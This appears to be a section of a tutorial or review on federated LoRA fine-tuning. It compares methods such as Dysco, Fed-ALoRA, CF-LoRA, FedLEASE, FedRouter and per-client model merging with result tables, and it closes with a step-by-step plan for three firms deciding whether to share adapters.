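### Adapters acting on other clients' data

Even if the server averages the updates correctly, one client's adapter still changes the model's output on another client's data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dysco*, show this for the sum of two adapters. If h₁ is the input that a layer receives when the model processes client 1's data, then:

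(W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)h₁ = (W + B₁A₁)h₁ + B₂A₂h₁

The first term on the right-hand side is the output that client 1 trained for, and B₂A₂h₁ is the interference from client 2. For example, suppose a maths problem gives h₁ = (1, 0), and the chat adapter has A₂ = (0.5, 1) and B₂ = 2. Then A₂h₁ = 0.5, so the chat adapter adds 1 to the layer's output. If A₂ were (0, 1), the adapter would add nothing, whatever the value of B₂.

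If the server takes the mean instead of the sum, it halves the interference, but it also halves client 1's own update. When two clients have similar tasks, client 1 benefits from client 2's training through the interference term B₂A₂h₁, so a method that removes the term also removes that benefit.

Dysco tries to give each client an A that responds weakly to the other clients' data. Each round has four steps:

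1. Each client runs the current model on its own data and finds the directions in which the layer inputs vary least from zero. It sends these directions to the server, but not the inputs themselves.
2. For each client, the server finds the directions that overlap most with those sent by the other clients. They become that client's starting A.
3. Each client trains its adapter, and the server aggregates the results.
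4. In the next round, the clients freeze that adapter and add a new one on top, because the layer inputs have changed in the meantime.

In a test on artificial data, Zhang and colleagues gave each client inputs from a separate set of directions, which is the ideal case for Dysco. With four clients, the final training loss was 0.05 with Dysco and 0.36 with FedAvg. The advantage shrinks when there are too many clients for each to have its own directions. A layer with 128 inputs has room for 32 clients with separate rank-4 adapters, and with 100 clients the losses were 0.30 with Dysco and 0.55 with FedAvg.

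They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on hospital notes, with four clients that each predicted one condition, such as liver disease. Dysco raised the average accuracy of FedAvg from 80.8 to 82.5, and that of FedAvgM, which adds momentum on the server, from 79.9 to 84.2. The extra computation made each round about 1% longer. The tasks were four diagnoses from the same kind of text, so this is weak evidence about clients whose tasks differ as much as maths and chat. The paper's theory also assumes that A stays fixed during local training, but in the experiments the clients trained both A and B.

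### Sharing only one factor

Another way to limit interference is to average only part of each adapter. In Fed-ALoRA, the federated version of Ban and Ji's design, each client trains A and B but sends only B to the server, which averages the B's. Each client keeps its own A. Sending only B halves the communication.

Ban and Ji tested it with eight clients, each holding a different text task from the FLAN collection, such as summarising. The scores measure word overlap with reference answers:

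| | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| Averaging A and B | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| Sharing only A | 81.2 | 83.7 |
| Sharing only B (Fed-ALoRA) | 82.5 | 84.3 |

Plain averaging matched or beat the specialists here, although the clients had eight different tasks. In the MaTU experiments it lost 25.6 points. The baselines probably explain part of the difference, because each specialist here trained only on its own client's data, while those in the MaTU comparison trained on pooled data from several clients. The text tasks may also be easier to combine, since an instruction specifies which one to do. On LLaMA2-7B, the main benefit of Fed-ALoRA over plain averaging is that it needs less communication.

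Fed-ALoRA averages the clients' updates only approximately. After each round, a client combines the average B with its own A, although the other clients trained their B's with different A's, so it has to adjust during the next round. Averaging is exact only if all clients hold the same A. FFA-LoRA ensures this by never training A, but it scored lower than plain averaging in three comparisons: 87.6 against 89.0 in the GLUE tests of Yi and colleagues, 78.3 against 80.8 on the hospital notes, and 81.1 against 82.2 in a test with clients from four GLUE tasks. Freezing half of the adapter seems to lower scores more than exact averaging raises them.

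### Grouping similar clients

If clients with different tasks harm each other, the server can restrict averaging to similar clients, but it has to identify them without seeing any data. *MAS* (Zhuang, Wen and colleagues, 2023), an early federated system, trained one model on all tasks for some rounds and then split the tasks into groups using the affinity measure of Fifty and colleagues. That works only if every client has data for all the tasks. The tutoring firm, for example, can't compute the loss on the retailer's chats.

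CF-LoRA compares the clients' adapters instead. For the first four rounds, the clients share A and keep their own B's. The server then measures the cosine similarity between every pair of B's and groups similar clients. For the remaining 46 rounds, A stays frozen and the server averages B within each group. This gives the exact average of the group's LoRA updates because all clients have the same A.

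Yi and colleagues compared clients by B because the clients' A's stayed similar while their B's grew apart as the data became more uneven. They take this to mean that A holds general knowledge. Ban and Ji's finding about random starting values suggests a simpler explanation, that the A's stayed similar because all of the CF-LoRA clients started from the same A. The grouping works under either explanation, but it requires a common starting A. Without one, clients with identical updates can have different B's, as in the two-number example, where B₁ = 1 and B₂ = −1.

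With 12 clients, CF-LoRA scored 90.5 on the GLUE test sets, against 89.0 for plain averaging. Random groups scored 88.0, so splitting the clients without regard to similarity lowered the score. All the clients in these tests had the same task and differed only in their mix of labels, and each client's test data had the same mix as its training data. When the mixes were extremely uneven, CF-LoRA's lead grew, with a score of 93.9 against 78.4. Some of that lead could come from groups in which nearly every example has the same label, since a model can score well there by favouring that label.

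Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive LoRA Experts Allocation and Selection for Federated Fine-Tuning*, tested grouping on clients with different tasks. Their method, FedLEASE, also groups clients by the similarity of their B matrices after a short period of local training. The server chooses the number of groups that gives the highest average silhouette score. For each client, let a be the mean distance to the others in its group and b the mean distance to the clients in the nearest other group. The client's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, so a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 give 0.75.

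There were 16 clients, four for each of four GLUE tasks, and the method sorted them into four groups. The average accuracies were:

| How the clients shared adapters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adapter for all, rank 4 | 82.0 |
| One adapter for all, rank 16 | 83.8 |
| A separate adapter from each client, combined by a router | 80.7 |
| Four group adapters, two used per input | 85.9 |
| Four group adapters, number used per input learned | 87.8 |

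Raising the shared adapter's rank from 4 to 16 recovered about half of its shortfall against the four groups with two adapters per input, so too little capacity probably caused part of the loss. Grouping did better than either extreme. But the silhouette score needs at least two groups, so it can't be used to detect when all clients belong in one group, which may be the best arrangement when they hold the same task. In another test, Wang and colleagues gave four clients data from one task, and a single shared adapter beat separate ones.

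The three firms can't gain much from this kind of grouping, because no two of them have the same task. They can only pair two and leave the third alone, or find more clients for each task.

### Routing requests to task adapters

Grouping whole clients is too coarse if each client has several tasks. *Task-Centric Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Talasso, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) describes FedRouter, a method that groups examples instead. Each client uses the pretrained model to turn its examples into lists of numbers called embeddings, and sorts similar embeddings into clusters. It sends the centre of each cluster to the server, which matches clusters across clients and averages the adapters trained on matching ones. For each request, the client computes an embedding and uses the adapter with the nearest centre. The centres reveal something about the clients' data,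 so the firms would have to agree to share them.

Talasso and colleagues tested FedRouter with Llama-3.2-1B, eight clients and four text tasks, with only 600 training examples per client. These are the word-overlap scores, with standard deviations over five runs:

| | One task per client | Two tasks per client | All four tasks per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 55.3 ± 0.5 | 52.5 ± 1.4 | 53.4 ± 0.5 |
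| Averaging A and B | 54.6 ± 1.2 | 55.0 ± 0.9 | 56.0 ± 1.0 |
| FedRouter | 56.1 ± 0.4 | 55.8 ± 1.9 | 56.6 ± 3.4 |

FedRouter outperforms plain averaging in every setting, but by at most 1.5 points. With several tasks per client, the difference is within the variation between runs. A version that trains every adapter in every round, which takes more computation, reached 57.5 with all four tasks.

Talasso and colleagues also trained each client on one task and tested it on all four. FedRouter scored 58.3 and the client-specific method that shares only A scored 24.7, which is the 136% improvement the paper claims. Plain averaging scored 57.0, so a single averaged model did nearly as well without a router.

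The methods' gains over plain averaging in these experiments are mostly small:

| Method | Clients in the test | Each client alone | Plain averaging | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-ALoRA, LLaMA2-7B | Eight text tasks | 79.7 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| CF-LoRA | One task, different label mixes | – | 89.0 | 90.5 |
| FedLEASE | Four tasks, four clients each | – | 82.2 | 87.8 |
| Dysco with FedAvg | Four diagnoses | – | 80.8 | 82.5 |
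| FedRouter | Four tasks, two clients each | 55.3 | 54.6 | 56.1 |

The rows use different models and scores, so only differences within a row are meaningful. A dash means the comparison did not include clients training alone. Without that baseline, a method can look successful even if every client would have done better training alone. FedLEASE has the largest gain, and it was tested with several clients for each of several distinct tasks, the setting that suits grouping best.

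### Deciding client by client

An average score over clients can hide worse results for some of them. Zou, Shisher and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Personalized Adaptation via Federated-Local Model Merging*, gave eight clients one commonsense-reasoning task each, with 1,000 training examples, and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. Clients training alone scored 72.1 on average, and the federated model scored 71.9 after 600 rounds. The federated model was 3.7 points better than the client's own model on a benchmark about social situations, but 4.0 points worse on one that tests sentence completion and 3.5 points worse on one that tests pronoun resolution.

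Zou and colleagues then mixed the two models on each client:

client's model = pretrained weights + λ × (federated update) + (1 − λ) × (local update)

They used a federated model from only 50 rounds, which scored 67.7 by itself. The mixtures averaged 74.2, and every client did better than it had alone. Zou and colleagues derive λ from estimates of how uncertain each update is, but trying eleven values from 0 to 1 on each client gave about the same accuracy. The mixture needs no router because each client has its own model for its task.

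The three firms could use these results to decide as follows:

1. **Train alone.** Each firm fine-tunes on its own data with two or three seeds and scores the results on private validation data, next to the pretrained model. It keeps this specialist whatever happens later.
2. **Run a pilot.** All firms start from the same pretrained model and the same A, train briefly, and send their adapters. The server averages the products. Each firm scores the result and reports only the score. If the average beats the pretrained model but not the specialists, the cause may be dilution, and a few more rounds or a larger server scale may fix it. If it is worse than the pretrained model, the updates are probably interfering, and the firms should shorten local training before they try anything more elaborate.
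3. **Let each firm refuse.** A firm uses the shared model only if it beats the firm's specialist by more than the usual variation between seeds. With 500 test questions and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error of a single score is already about 2 points, so a small firm may need more test data before it can decide.
4. **Try a personal part.** A firm that refuses can still mix the shared model with its specialist, at no cost in communication. If that fails, the firms can share only B and keep their own A's.
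5. **Group the clients.** If several firms still refuse and some of the clients have similar tasks, the server groups them by their B's. The groups should beat both random groups of the same size and a single average over all clients.

Using the shared model and contributing to it are separate decisions. Suppose the tutoring firm and the software firm both gain from the shared model, but the retailer's chat score drops from 50 to 44, so the retailer keeps its specialist model. The other two should then repeat the pilot without the chat updates to see whether those updates were helping them. If so, they have a reason to ask the retailer to keep sending updates.
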